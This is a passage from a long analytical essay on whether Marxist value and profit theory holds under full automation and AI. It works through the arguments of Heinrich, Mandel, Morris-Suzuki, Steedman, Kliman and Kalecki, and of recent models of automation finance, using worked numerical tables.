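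The autonomists, mostly Italian Marxists who emerged from the workers' movement of the 1960s, located the general intellect in people rather than machines. *Vectors for Workers* (Pasquinelli, 2025) describes how Romano Alquati studied the Olivetti computer factory and concluded that workers produce information all day through small decisions and measurements. In 1990 Paolo Virno broadened the general intellect to include the knowledge people use when they think and communicate together, as well as the knowledge built into machines. According to *Marx, Automation and the Future of Work* (Kosar, 2024), Virno, Antonio Negri and Carlo Vercellone concluded that labour time was already ceasing to determine value.

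AI makes it harder to defend the autonomist reading, which holds that the knowledge that matters exists mainly in people, so owners cannot take it from them. Companies have trained language models on an enormous amount of human writing, and the models can now do much of the thinking and communicating that Virno had in mind. Pasquinelli describes AI as collective knowledge that companies have accumulated in a statistical model, which is close to Marx's original account of knowledge passing into machines.

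### Readings that expect more wage workers

Heinrich (2013), in *The ‘Fragment on Machines’*, argues that Marx was right to drop the argument. In 1858 Marx had not yet clearly distinguished concrete labour, such as weaving, from abstract labour, the socially average labour time that counts as value. A power loom reduces the weaver's part in making cloth, but the cloth's value still consists of labour, including the labour that went into the loom. Labour time therefore remains the measure of value even if very little of the labour is weaving.

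Heinrich also thinks the economic crisis of 1857 influenced the Fragment. Marx expected the crisis to bring revolution and hurried to finish his book in time, but the crisis soon passed and capitalism came out stronger.

Heinrich argues that in *Capital*, Marx treated the great contradiction as a riddle with a simple answer. The eighteenth-century economist François Quesnay had asked why producers who care only about exchange value keep trying to reduce the exchange value of their products. Marx answered that capitalists care about surplus value, which rises when necessities become cheaper. In the example of the eight-hour day, if the worker's necessities take two hours to produce instead of four, her employer gets six hours of surplus labour instead of four.

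This is a convincing reply to the claim that capitalism must break down once machines do most of the direct work. It is less convincing for full automation. Heinrich can trace the value of cloth to the people who built the loom, but if robots built the loom and mined the iron, there would be no labour to trace. Although the riddle's solution does not cover this case, the argument about profit does, because an employer cannot gain surplus labour without workers.

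Kosar argues that Marx expected automation and wage labour to grow together. Suppose a firm pays 300 workers a total of €3,000 and spends €9,000 on machines and materials. New machines replace 100 workers, so wages fall to €2,000 and spending on machines and materials rises to €10,000. The cheaper product wins customers, and the firm doubles in size. It now employs 400 people, even though it needs fewer for each unit of output. On this reading, writers who use the Fragment to predict a society without work see that machines replace workers but overlook that owners invest their profits and hire more.

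Kosar's main example is Amazon, which had about 30,000 robots in 2015 and more than 200,000 in 2019. By his figures, its workforce grew from 24,300 in 2010 to over 1.5 million in 2023. He also reports that the number of workers worldwide rose from about 1 billion in 1990 to more than 1.75 billion in 2021. These figures show that automation and employment can grow together, but not that one causes the other. Amazon grew partly by taking business from other shops, and the world total also rose because the population grew and people left family farms.

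Kosar's reading of Marx is stronger than Mason's because it fits both *Capital* and much of the Fragment. Its accuracy as a forecast depends on how much labour each machine replaces. In Kosar's example, the firm has to increase its sales by half to keep all 300 workers. If AI let ten people do the work of 300, the firm would have to increase its sales thirtyfold.

### Mandel's inner limit

The Belgian economist Ernest Mandel applied the theory to full automation in *Late Capitalism*, first published in the early 1970s. *Robots and Capitalism* (Morris-Suzuki, 1984) quotes his claim that automation brings capitalism to its "absolute inner limit". Marx's law allowed total surplus value to grow while the rate of profit fell, but Mandel argued that in the last stage of automation total surplus value would also shrink, because production would employ less and less living labour. He concluded that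 capitalism was incompatible with full automation, and that automation therefore could not spread to all of production.

Even if full automation would destroy profit for owners as a group, it does not follow that full automation is impossible under capitalism, because no single firm decides whether it happens. Marx's own account of competition explains why each firm would keep replacing workers, because early adopters gain and firms that wait lose money. Kosar also argues that full automation is impossible under capitalism because it would end surplus value, and his argument has the same problem.

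Falling profits might still halt automation before it replaced every worker, because firms would stop investing if new machines no longer earned enough to justify buying them. But that would leave a depressed economy with many people unemployed, so wage labour would still be insecure.

Mandel anticipated the objection that automation moves workers from factories into laboratories and design offices, where they still produce surplus value. He replied that capitalism could not turn all workers into scientists, because that would undermine the hierarchy employers need, in which some people plan the work and others carry it out.

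### Surplus value from software

Morris-Suzuki accepted that capitalism could not survive the automation of all work, but thought it could last a long time with highly automated factories. She began with an example common in the press at the time, a skilled spray painter guiding a robot's arm through a job. The robot records the movements and can then repeat them without the painter. Earlier machines contained knowledge in their mechanical design, but software separates knowledge from both the machine and the worker, so a firm can own and sell it.

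Writing software takes labour, so the people who write it can produce surplus value. But software never wears out, and its value is spread over everything it helps to make. A program that took 1,000 hours to write would add 100 hours of programming to each product if it made ten, but only 3.6 seconds if it made a million. Unless the owner can keep competitors from using the technique, prices fall and the profit disappears. The firm then needs a new program or a new product, and more people to develop it. Morris-Suzuki called this a perpetual innovation economy, in which surplus value comes mainly from creating new ways to produce things.

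Her evidence came from Japan, where the number of robots rose from about 3,000 in 1978 to over 19,000 in 1982. Between the mid-1970s and 1982, manufacturing employment grew by 3% and the profit rate stayed between 5% and 6%. The number of technical and professional workers rose by 29.4% from 1975 to 1982, compared with 4.3% for production workers. These figures fit her theory, but she acknowledged that they did not disprove Mandel's, since Japan's robots might have been too new or too few to affect profits.

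Morris-Suzuki also answered Mandel's point about scientists by arguing that employers could divide research and design into routine tasks, as they had divided factory work, and keep the hierarchy. She cited architects who could only arrange standard elements on a screen, and a Japanese government guide that told companies to make researchers report their results on uniform forms. Most people in such an economy would do intellectual work without the independence or bargaining power of scientists.

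However, routine tasks are also easier to automate. Morris-Suzuki expected machines to gradually take over innovation as well, and wrote that Mandel's limit "recedes, but does not disappear". Software development has already moved partly in that direction with the automation of code review. If AI takes over the design of new products and programs too, innovation will no longer supply the surplus value she expected from it.

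### Surplus value from services

Milanovic looks for surplus value in work that people do better than machines or that customers prefer a person to do. He wrote in 2026 that, as far as he knew, nobody had asked what AI would mean in Marxist terms. But Morris-Suzuki had raised much the same question about robots and software in 1984, and Steedman replied to her in 1985.

Milanovic's solution relies on Marx's account of how competition equalises profits. In *Capital Vol. III Part II*, Marx compared five industries with the same amount of capital but different proportions of labour. Owners move capital from low-profit industries to high-profit ones. Supply shrinks and prices rise in the industries they leave, while prices fall in those they enter, until every industry earns the same rate of profit. Marx likened capitalists to shareholders in one large company, who divide the total surplus according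 to how much each has invested. One of his five industries, with 95 of constant capital and 5 of wages, produces 5 of surplus value but receives 22 in profit.

Suppose one sector of the economy is almost fully automated, another provides human services such as nursing, sport and teaching, and the rate of exploitation is 100% in both.

| | Automated sector | Human services | Whole economy |
|---|---|---|---|
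| Constant capital (c) | 990 | 100 | 1,090 |
| Wages (v) | 10 | 400 | 410 |
| Surplus value produced | 10 | 400 | 410 |
| Rate of profit without equalisation | 1% | 80% | |
| Rate of profit after equalisation | 27.3% | 27.3% | 27.3% |
| Profit received | 273 | 137 | 410 |

The automated sector produces 10 of surplus value and receives about 273. The other 263 is transferred through prices, because services sell for 263 less than their value and automated goods sell for 263 more. An AI company could therefore earn large profits with hardly any employees without disproving Marx's theory. Those profits would not support the theory either, since a theory in which machines produce value would also predict them.

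The arrangement works only if human services grow along with the automated sector. If the automated sector becomes ten times as large and services stay the same, total surplus value rises only from 410 to 500 while total capital rises from 1,500 to 10,500, so the rate of profit falls to 4.8%. Milanovic accepts that human services have to keep growing.

Marx anticipated part of this solution in his fourth counteracting tendency. He wrote that workers who lose their jobs to machines provide cheap labour for new industries, especially luxury trades, whose high profits raise the general rate of profit. But he expected these industries to mechanise gradually like the others. Milanovic's second sector would have to avoid mechanising, and whether it can depends on how long customers keep paying extra for work done by people.

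In Marx's theory, whether work produces surplus value also depends on who employs the worker. A cook produces surplus value if a restaurant company employs her to make a profit, but not if a rich family hires her as a servant or if she owns the restaurant and works alone. Nurses in public hospitals and self-employed therapists and coaches don't produce it either. Hundreds of millions of people could therefore work in human services and still add little to profits, unless companies employ most of them as wage workers.

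## Whether an economy without workers could make profits

In Marx's theory, an economy without workers would produce no surplus value, so its owners would make no profit. The Russian mathematical economist Vladimir Dmitriev reached the opposite conclusion in an 1898 essay on Ricardo, which became part of his *Economic Essays* (1904). He imagined an economy in which machines make everything, including more machines, without human labour. He argued that the owners could still earn a profit, essentially the same as the profit of owners who employ people.

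An economy without workers could make profits if its machines produced more machines than wore out. Suppose ten machines wear out after a year but make eleven new ones first. At $100 per machine, the owner uses up $1,000 worth of machines and ends the year with $1,100 worth, a profit of 10%. At $5 per machine, the owner uses up $50 worth and ends with $55 worth, which is also a 10% profit. The rate of profit doesn't depend on the price of a machine, as long as that price is the same at the start and end of the year.

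### Steedman's three industries

Real economies use many goods to make many others. Ian Steedman's 1985 reply to Morris-Suzuki used an example with three industries. Only the software industry employs anyone, and L is the amount of labour it uses. Software and hardware last for one period.

| Industry | Software used | Hardware used | Labour | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 1 | 1 | L | 5 software |
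| Hardware | 3 | 5 | 0 | 8 hardware |
| Consumption goods | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 consumption good |
| Total used | 5 | 8 | L | |

The economy makes exactly as much software and hardware as it uses up, and it has one consumption good left over. Let x be the price of software, y the price of hardware, w the wage and r the rate of profit. The consumption good has a price of 1. If every industry earns the same rate of profit and pays wages at the end of the period, then:

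(x + y)(1 + r) + wL = 5x

(3x + 5y)(1 + r) = 8y

(x + 2y)(1 + r) = 1

In each equation, revenue from sales equals the cost of inputs plus profit and any wages. Given L and w, the equations determine both prices and the rate of profit.

With labour L = 1 and a wage of 0.5, software costs 0.226, hardware costs 0.328 and the rate of profit is 13.31%. Workers and owners each receive half of the consumption good. With L = 0, software costs 0.115, hardware costs 0.322 and the rate of profit is 31.73%. Profits of 0.139 in software, 0.620 in hardware and 0.241 in consumption goods add up to 1, so the owners receive the whole consumption good, although nobody has worked and surplus value is zero.

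Solving the same equations for intermediate amounts of labour shows what happens as automation advances. The wage stays at 0.5 per unit of labour.

| Labour (L) | Surplus value, in units of labour | Profit, in consumption goods | Rate of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 21.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.95 | 29.6% |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 31.7% |

Surplus value falls to zero while profit doubles. A defender of Marx could answer that the rate of profit measured in labour also rises, from 11.5% in the first row to 21.9% in the third, because the machines contain less labour too, which is the effect of cheaper machines described in the previous section. But in the last row surplus value and the value of the machines are both zero, so the rate measured in labour is undefined, while the price equations still give a rate of profit.

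Labour appears in these equations only through the wage bill, wL, so removing the workers has the same effect on prices and profits as making them work for nothing. Marx thought owners would earn a maximum rate of profit if wages were zero. According to Gehrke and Kurz (2006), in *Sraffa on von Bortkiewicz*, the Cambridge economist Piero Sraffa admired this part of Marx's work, in which Marx recognised that production always uses up earlier products, so the rate of profit has a limit even if workers get nothing. Marx saw unpaid workers and absent workers as opposite cases, because unpaid workers produce the most surplus value and absent workers produce none. In Steedman's example, the owners receive the same goods whether the workers are unpaid or absent.

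### Why a physical surplus is enough

Owners can make a profit if the economy produces more than it uses up. Ricardo and his contemporary Robert Torrens both considered the simplest case (Kurz 2006). If the economy produces 10% more of every good than it uses up, the rate of profit is 10% at any set of prices. Usually the surplus is larger for some goods than for others. In Steedman's economy, it consists entirely of the consumption good. Software and hardware firms still make profits, because competition raises the prices of their products until they earn as much on their capital as the firms that make the consumption good.

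Marx tried to calculate the rate of profit first, from labour values, and then use it to find prices. Kurz explains why this generally fails. The rate of profit is the ratio of the surplus to the capital, and both consist of many different goods, so we cannot compare them without prices. But prices include profit, so they depend on the rate of profit. Sraffa solved this by calculating prices and the rate of profit together, and Steedman used his method.

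Marx singled out labour power because workers can work for longer than it takes to produce what they live on. Other inputs have a similar property. *Humans, Robots and Values* (Renaud and Cockshott, 2016) gives the example of oil. Producing a barrel of oil takes less than a barrel, even counting the oil used to make the equipment. The same is true of hardware in Steedman's example. Each unit of software takes a quarter of a unit of hardware, directly and indirectly, so making 8 units of hardware takes 5.75 units of hardware, or about 0.72 each. If making one unit of hardware took more than one unit, the economy would run down and nobody could make a lasting profit.

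Steedman's result therefore depends on the engineering assumption that machines can replace themselves and produce a surplus without human help. Ray and Mookherjee's condition that robots can reproduce is similar. If mines or power stations still needed workers, their wages would come out of the surplus. Scarce land would let landowners take part of the surplus as rent, but this would only change how it is divided among owners.

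### Okishio's theorem

Steedman compared economies with and without workers. Nobuo Okishio's 1961 theorem applies to the changes in production methods that would lead from one to the other. It assumes that firms adopt a new method only if it lowers their costs at current prices, that competition then equalises the rate of profit across industries, and that an hour's wage buys the same goods as before. Under these assumptions, the general rate of profit rises, unless the new method affects only luxury goods, in which case it stays the same.

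The shirt example in the previous section shows where Okishio departed from Marx. The new machines make 120 shirts for an outlay of 100. In Marx's account, competition lowers the price until the rate of profit has fallen from 20% to 10%. In Okishio's account, the price stops falling when shirtmakers earn as much as other firms. At a price of 1.00, they would already earn 20%. Shirts would be cheaper for workers, so every employer could pay lower money wages without reducing what workers can buy. The general rate of profit would therefore rise slightly above 20%.

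The assumption about wages matters while there are still many workers. If Steedman's software industry halves its labour but the wage rises from 0.5 to 1.2, the rate of profit falls from 13.3% to 10.3%. Kliman (2007) points out in *Reclaiming Marx's "Capital"* that higher wages cause this kind of fall, and that the new machines make it smaller. When hardly any labour is left, even a very high wage reduces profit only slightly.

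### Robot firms with no human customers

Steedman's owners consume the whole surplus. They could instead use it to build more machines, a case the mathematician John von Neumann analysed in a model published in English in 1945. His economy produces goods in the same proportions in which it uses them, and puts everything it makes back into production. He showed that the rate of growth then equals the rate of profit, and that one set of prices allows every industry to earn that rate. Labour has no special role in the model, because workers are another product, made from food, clothes and other necessities.

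Renaud and Cockshott point out that the same mathematics works if robots replace the workers. Firms run by robots could trade with one another and make profits without any human consumers, using all their output to make more machines and robots. Steedman's software and hardware industries could grow like this if they stopped supplying the consumption-goods industry. With about 107 software firms for every 100 hardware firms, the stocks of both goods would grow by 31.73% each period, the same as the rate of profit. After a hundred periods they would be nearly a trillion times as large, so physical limits would stop the growth fairly soon.

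Renaud and Cockshott also describe a version without growth, in which the whole surplus goes to luxuries for the robots' owners. This is presumably much closer to what owners would want, and it is the case in Steedman's example. Workers would be unnecessary to business in either version, and Renaud and Cockshott fear how the owners and the state might then treat them.

Renaud and Cockshott reach this conclusion even though they support the labour theory of value for today's economy. They cite studies that find a correlation of more than 95% between the labour needed to produce an industry's output and what that output sells for. Kliman considers such correlations spurious, since large industries both use more labour and sell more. Renaud and Cockshott think labour is connected to prices because people, unlike machines, can do almost any kind of work. In their view, robots that could do the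 same would end this connection, but profits would continue. They also note that the usual prediction of falling profits assumes that every industry still needs people, as Japan's industries did when their robots multiplied and the country's returns on capital fell.

### Whether competition would remove the profit

In *The Relevance of Marx's Value Theory in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Ross (2023) argues that competition would eliminate profit from machines. If a robot made goods worth more than the robot cost, investors would buy more such robots until the price of the goods fell to the robot's cost. He applies this to a robot that works ten hours a day, spending four hours maintaining and reproducing itself and six making a widget. Ross concludes that the price of widgets would fall to zero, because the robot costs its owner nothing to replace.

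But the owner could use the robot's six hours to make more robots instead, and will choose widgets only if they sell for at least as much as those robots would. The price of widgets reaches zero only if there are already so many robots that nobody wants another. Steedman's firms also face competition, but they still earn 31.73% because lower machine prices reduce their costs as well as their revenue.

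### Kliman's objection about time

The reply to Ross assumes that costs and revenue fall together. Kliman argues that they do not, because firms buy their inputs before they sell their output. If prices fall in between, the firm has bought its inputs at the old prices but must sell its output at the new, lower ones. This idea is central to the temporal single-system interpretation of Marx. "Temporal" means that inputs keep the price they had when the firm bought them, and "single-system" means that values and prices help determine each other.

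Kliman's main example is an economy that grows only corn and plants the whole harvest as next year's seed. Each hour of labour adds $1 of value. He leaves out wages to keep the example simple.

| Year | Seed (bushels) | Harvest (bushels) | Hours of labour | Price at planting | Price at harvest | Profit in corn | Profit in money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 80 | 80 | $5.00 | $5.00 | 25% | 25% |
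| 2 | 80 | 100 | 100 | $5.00 | $5.00 | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 100 | 130 | 100 | $5.00 | $4.62 | 30% | 20% |
| 4 | 130 | 175 | 100 | $4.62 | $4.00 | 34.6% | 16.7% |

In the third year, farmers plant seed that cost $500, and 100 hours of labour add $100 in value. The harvest is worth $600, a profit of 20%, even though farmers have 30% more corn than they planted. Okishio's method would value the seed at the price after the harvest. With labour still adding $100, that price would be $3.33, and the seed would count as an investment of only $333. Kliman objects that a later price cannot change what the farmers paid for the seed.

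The economist David Laibman defended Okishio's method by arguing that investors care about what their equipment would cost to replace today. Kliman and Alan Freeman answered that investors compare today's cost with the prices they expect in the future. A firm that uses computers to make computers, for example, would be naive to ignore how much cheaper computers will be by the time it sells its own. This is a good answer. Duncan Foley, another of their critics, accepted that their examples show profit can fall in cases where Okishio's theorem seems to rule it out.

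Kliman's corn economy still has workers, but Heteconomist's *Implications of a Purely Mechanized Economy* applies the temporal interpretation to an economy without any. One fully robotic industry can still earn the average rate of profit if other industries employ people, as in the two-sector example in the previous section. If no industry employs people, there is no new value and no profit in Marx's sense, only a physical surplus. In the example with ten machines, the owner pays $1,000 for them. No labour adds value, so the eleven new machines are also worth $1,000 in total, or about $91 each, and the owner makes no money from having 10% more machines.

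This reasoning implies that, with relative prices unchanged, all prices in Steedman's economy have to fall by about 24% each period to keep profits at zero. This is strange because the same factories produce the same goods every period, and the owners still receive a consumption good each time.

Prices would fall like this only if the money value of output depended on hours of labour. Kliman takes this assumption from Marx, but no central bank follows such a rule. If the central bank kept the price of machines at $100, the owner's accounts would show a profit of $100. Kliman accepts that money profits can differ from profits in value terms. In another version of the corn example, where the money value of an hour's labour grows by 20% a year, the profit rate in money falls from 50% to 40%. He also says he is defending the consistency of Marx's theory, not its truth. His argument is a strong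 reply to the claim that Okishio proved Marx illogical, but a much weaker reason to expect the owners of automated factories to end up with nothing.

Falling prices could still do harm. A firm that had borrowed money to buy machines could be unable to repay the loan even if it had more machines than before. Owners might also prefer to hold cash, since its purchasing power would grow as fast as their stock of machines. These problems would depend on monetary policy and could also occur in an economy with workers.

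### Value as a relation between people

Value-form theorists treat value as a relation between people who work separately and depend on the market to connect their work, rather than as a physical property that labour puts into products. Kliman traces the school to Marxists who, after Steedman's earlier criticisms in the 1970s, left the calculation of prices to Sraffa's followers and kept Marx's account of what value is. On this view, Steedman's equations presuppose the society they are supposed to describe. Prices and profit belong to a system in which most people must sell their labour power, and without wage labour the same figures in a firm's accounts would mean something else.

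Ross, whose argument is similar, stresses that Marx traced profit to wage labour rather than to human effort in general. Einstein's theory of relativity eventually made industry far more productive, but he developed it in his spare time. In Marx's terms, only his paid work at the patent office contributed to profit. A slave likewise produces a surplus for the owner but no surplus value. Ross compares a self-reproducing robot to a slave and concludes that an economy run by such robots would not be capitalist.

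Steedman's equations cannot refute this claim, because it is about what "value" and "profit" mean. But the definition doesn't prove that the owners would have no income. Slave plantations in the American South sold cotton for money, and their owners calculated the return on their investment. A value-form theorist can reply that the plantations sold to mills that employed wage workers, and that a fully automated economy would have no such customers. That is a real difference, but Steedman's firms can sell to one another.

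The value-form argument is right that Steedman's example assumes something it doesn't explain, which is that the firms have different owners and therefore need prices. If one person owned all three industries, they would still produce the same consumption good, but the owner could move software and hardware between factories without selling anything. There would be a surplus, but no need for prices or a rate of profit. The technology can therefore produce a surplus, but the surplus becomes profit only if ownership remains divided and the owners trade.

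### Machines that create value

*Inhuman Power* (2019), by Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff, keeps Marx's link between labour and value but argues that sufficiently general machines could do the labour. An AI that could learn any job might have what Marx called labour power, the general ability to work, which a loom lacks.

Marx thought human work was special because people imagine the result before they begin. The book discussed in Khreiche's *Book Review* (2020) challenges this view with research on animals and with AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and seemed to play creatively. Renaud and Cockshott also doubt Marx's distinction, since chimpanzees use tools and some spiders appear to plan a route to their prey. They think people differ from animals in combining hands, language and an understanding of other minds.

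If machines can create value, full automation would not end surplus value, and capitalism could outlast human employment. In a DigiLabour interview, Dyer-Witheford warns that people who hope AI will free them from capital may instead find that "capital becomes free from the human".

Ian Wright reaches a similar conclusion in Cosmonaut's *Why Machines Don't Create Value* (2021), even though he defends Marx. As Ross summarises the argument, people create value because they invent ways to get more output from fewer inputs, which ordinary machines cannot do. Wright accepts that advanced AI could eventually do this. AI agents already carry out part of their developers' research, and it is hard to argue that they fail this test.

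The difficulty for *Inhuman Power* is Marx's condition that workers own their labour power and sell it for a limited time. A firm that owns its AI does not buy labour power from it, so the AI is in the position of a slave or an ordinary machine. It would need the legal right to sell its own labour power to become a wage worker in Marx's sense, and no existing AI has that right. Treating machines as workers also makes no difference to what the owners receive. If we call the ten machines in Dmitriev's kind of economy workers, and the ten that replace them their wages, then the eleventh is surplus value, but it is the same machine the owner previously counted as profit.

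### Disagreements about facts and about words

Mandel treated the disappearance of surplus value as an absolute limit to capitalism. Whether profit would disappear too depends on what profit means, which no discovery about robots could settle. If profit means surplus value, the limit follows from the definition, since an economy without labour has no surplus value. But Steedman's example shows that profit can continue without workers if it means what owners have left after replacing what they used up.

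Other parts of the dispute do depend on facts. One is whether machines will become able to run mines, chip factories and power stations, and to replace themselves, without any people. The others are whether money prices will fall faster than firms can repay their debts, and whether one company will end up owning so much that it has little need to trade. The Marxist replies are most useful on these last two points, because Steedman's equations assume stable prices and separate owners. The equations hold however the owners spend their profit, but the quantities in his example balance only if someone buys the consumption good in every period, and without wages only the owners have the income to buy it.

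## Who would buy the output and finance the machines

Most households pay for what they buy out of wages. A firm that replaces its workers with machines cuts its costs, but it also takes income away from other firms' customers. If every firm does this, the economy may produce more than people can afford to buy, a problem economists call underconsumption. Milanovic argues that underconsumption would be fatal to a fully automated capitalism even in neoclassical theory, because with wages close to zero, demand would fall so far short of output that the rate of profit would drop to zero or near it.

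This argument leaves out spending by owners. Selling output worth 100 creates incomes of 100, so whatever firms stop paying in wages goes to owners as profit or to customers as lower prices. In standard neoclassical growth models, owners spend all their income on consumption or new machines. If they want to save more than firms want to invest, interest rates fall until firms borrow the difference. In these models, the loss of wages changes who buys the output, but all of it is still sold.

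The idea goes back to the French economist Jean-Baptiste Say, who argued in 1803 that supply creates its own demand. Kotlikoff, in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, explains it with Joe, who makes shoes, and Sally, who makes pizza. Each can use what they make to buy what the other makes. But if neither is sure that the other will buy, both may pick berries instead.

A lasting shortage of demand therefore requires an assumption beyond the absence of wages. For example, owners might prefer to hold cash or safe bonds, and interest rates might be unable to fall far enough to change their minds. Keynes made a serious argument of this kind.

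### How owners' spending determines profit

The Polish economist Michał Kalecki worked out in the 1930s what profits depend on when demand can fall short. Leaving aside government and foreign trade, firms sell goods to workers, consumption goods to owners, and machines to other firms. They pay out the proceeds as wages and profits. If workers spend everything they earn, wages appear on both sides and cancel out:

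Profits = investment + owners' consumption

This equation is true by definition. Kalecki added that owners can decide how much to spend but not how much to earn, so their spending determines their profits. If owners consume 40 and invest 60, an output of 100 sells even though nobody earns a wage. If they spend only 80, firms sell only 80 and the owners' income falls to 80.

The table shows what happens as wages disappear.

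| Wages as a share of output | Owners' spending | Output sold | Total wages | Total profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 20% | 40 | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| 0% | 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 0% | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

In the first three rows, the owners earn 40 because they spend 40. Eliminating all wages cuts sales by 60% and ruins the workers, but total profits don't change. Profits would fall to zero only if the owners stopped spending. A reader made this point in reply to Milanovic, and expected an initial shock followed by a new equilibrium based on owners' consumption alone.

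The third row is unlikely to last, however, because firms that can sell only 40% of what they could make have little reason to build more machines. Investment would probably fall, and profits would fall with it until they roughly equalled owners' consumption plus the cost of replacing old equipment. To keep output at 100, owners would have to raise their spending from 40 to 100, and much of the increase would probably have to be investment.

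### What investment would be for

Marxists argued about this long before AI. Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky, an economist in the Russian Empire, held from the 1890s that capitalism could keep growing while consumption shrank, as long as its industries expanded in the right proportions. In 1905 he imagined an extreme case in which machines had replaced every worker except one. That worker would run all the machinery, producing new machines and the owners' consumption goods, and capital would keep growing undisturbed.

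In *The Accumulation of Capital* (1913), Rosa Luxemburg asked who the growing output was for. Firms might mine more coal to make more steel, and use the steel to build machines for mining coal, but she thought this was circular and absurd. She concluded that capitalism needed buyers outside itself, such as peasants and colonies, and would break down once it had absorbed them all. Her theory of breakdown was mainly about demand, although Milanovic lists her among the Marxists who expected mechanisation to drive profits to zero.

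Suppose owners consume 40 a year and never want more, every 3 spent on new machines adds 1 to yearly output, and machines do not wear out. If output starts at 100, owners must invest the other 60 for all of it to be sold. That raises output to 120 the next year, so they must then invest 80. After ten years output is about 1,105, and 96% of it must go into new machines. In von Neumann's model this can continue until the economy meets physical limits. But if investors lost confidence and halved their investment in the tenth year, sales would fall by almost half, because consumers buy so little of the output.

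Kalecki returned to the dispute in a 1967 essay and thought each side was half right. Luxemburg was wrong to insist on outside buyers, since one firm's order for machines creates demand just as a peasant's order for cloth does. Tugan-Baranovsky had shown that growth without mass consumption was possible, but he had given no reason to expect it. Capitalists decide individually how much to invest, and they usually build factories because customers are waiting.

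Owners of automated firms could still have reasons to invest. They might want to consume more later, outbuild their rivals, fund huge projects such as settling other planets, or become richer. No rule of economics requires ordinary households to be the final customers. But investment driven by a few owners' ambitions could be much less steady than investment that supplies millions of households with food and clothes.

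### Lower wages and too little saving

Some economists worry that automation might leave too little saving to pay for machines. This is the opposite of underconsumption, which happens when owners want to save more than firms want to invest.

*Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery* (Sachs and Kotlikoff, 2012) models people who live for two periods. The young do unskilled work, spend half their wages and invest the other half in machines and their own skills. When they are old, they live on the returns and leave no inheritance. Machines and skills last one period, so each generation's wages pay for the next period's capital.

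In the model, machines and unskilled workers do the same work, and skilled work is needed alongside it. Then each machine unexpectedly becomes ten times as productive. The table gives the results, with consumption calculated from the model's wages, saving and output.

| | Before the change | When machines improve | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage of the young | 5.10 | 2.53 | 2.03 |
| Machines | 1.13 | 1.13 | 0.57 |
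| Skills | 1.42 | 1.42 | 0.44 |
| Output | 18.11 | 51.88 | 22.66 |
| Consumption of the young | 2.55 | 1.27 | 1.02 |
| Consumption of the old | 13.01 | 49.35 | 20.63 |

People who are old when the machines improve get a windfall. The young earn and save half as much as before, so the next generation starts with fewer machines and skills. Output falls to less than half its peak but stays 25% above its original level.

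The word "misery" in the title depends on how the model measures welfare. In the long run, people consume about 39% more over their lives than before, but nearly all of their consumption comes in old age. They consume 60% less in youth, and by the model's measure of welfare that loss outweighs the 59% gain in old age. The young cannot borrow against their future income, because the only people with money to lend will be dead before the loan falls due. Sachs and Kotlikoff show that a government could make every generation better off by taxing the first windfall and investing part of it for the young.

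*Robots Are Us* (2015), by Seth Benzell, Kotlikoff, Guillermo LaGarda and Sachs, describes a boom that undermines itself. In its model, young people either write code or provide services. When code starts to last longer, coders' wages rise, the young save more, and the economy grows. But the old code remains in use, so firms eventually need fewer coders, and wages and saving fall. The capital stock can then shrink so much that output ends up lower than if the technology had never improved.

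Kotlikoff describes this as a lack of demand destroying supply. In the model, though, customers buy everything firms produce, and output falls because people cannot afford to save enough. More spending by owners would therefore make things worse, although it would help in Kalecki's economy.

Better robots do not always have this effect. *Robots* (Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, 2015) finds that harm to young workers and later generations is more likely when people save little and when workers' productivity depends heavily on ordinary capital. In some versions of the model, small improvements in robots make later generations worse off, but large ones make them better off.

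Renaud and Cockshott reject the model by Benzell and his colleagues as too far removed from real capitalism, because it leaves out firms that own robots and assumes that workers' savings pay for all investment. Their objection is strong, since real companies pay for much of their equipment out of profits and many rich people die with fortunes they never spent. In the long run in Sachs and Kotlikoff's example, the old consume 20.63 while the young invest 1.01, so investment would double if the old reinvested just 5% of their income.

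Kotlikoff answers that there is little evidence that people care enough about later generations to save for them. Companies can save by retaining profits, but this only partly meets the objection, because shareholders who want to spend those profits can sell their shares. Someone must then buy the shares, however, and owners with billions cannot easily spend it all on consumption. Kotlikoff suggests that they would move abroad whatever they could not spend. That might deprive one country of capital, but it would still finance machines somewhere. The more concentrated ownership becomes, the less plausible it is that automation will run out of savings to finance it.

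### Automation that pays for itself

In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) ask when owners could finance further automation without workers' savings. They treat AI as artificial labour, which does tasks as a worker does but can be owned and multiplied by investors like machines. "Automation breakaway" is the point at which saving out of income from capital and artificial labour covers the investment needed to maintain existing systems and continue automating.

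Suppose owners save 40% of their income and automation needs an investment of 30 a year.

| | Before breakaway | After breakaway |
|---|---|---|
| Income from ordinary capital | 50 | 50 |
| Income from AI | 20 | 30 |
| Wages | 30 | 20 |
| Owners' saving | 28 | 32 |
| Investment needed | 30 | 30 |

In the first column, owners are short by 2. If workers save a tenth of their wages, they supply 3, enough to close the gap. In the second column, owners have 2 to spare and could continue even if workers saved nothing. Workers still earn a fifth of all income there and may still do many tasks, so breakaway can come long before full automation. If owners consumed most of their profits, an economy could also automate almost everything and still rely on workers' savings.

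Edhan and Hellman find that automation can bring breakaway closer even when it reduces output. Suppose another step of automation lowers total income in the first column from 100 to 98 but raises AI's part from 20 to 27. Ordinary capital still receives half, or 49, and wages fall to 22. Owners now save 30.4, which is just enough. The economy is poorer, but more of its income goes to people whose saving pays for machines. It is less clear why competing firms would take such a step, since Edhan and Hellman assume a required pace of automation instead of deriving it from firms' decisions.

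Breakaway may not last, because automation could become more expensive as it spreads. In the simplest version of the model, automating another 1% of all tasks costs five times as much when machines already do 90% of tasks as when they do 50%. If the investment needed in the example rose from 30 to 35, AI income would have to reach 37.5 for owners to cover it alone. But the required pace of automation might slow as fewer tasks remained, which would limit the cost.

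Workers can lose their role as savers without becoming poorer. As in Yango's model, more artificial labour reduces total wages only if it substitutes easily enough for people. In the example, where ordinary capital receives 50% of income, the elasticity of substitution between artificial and human labour would have to be above 2.

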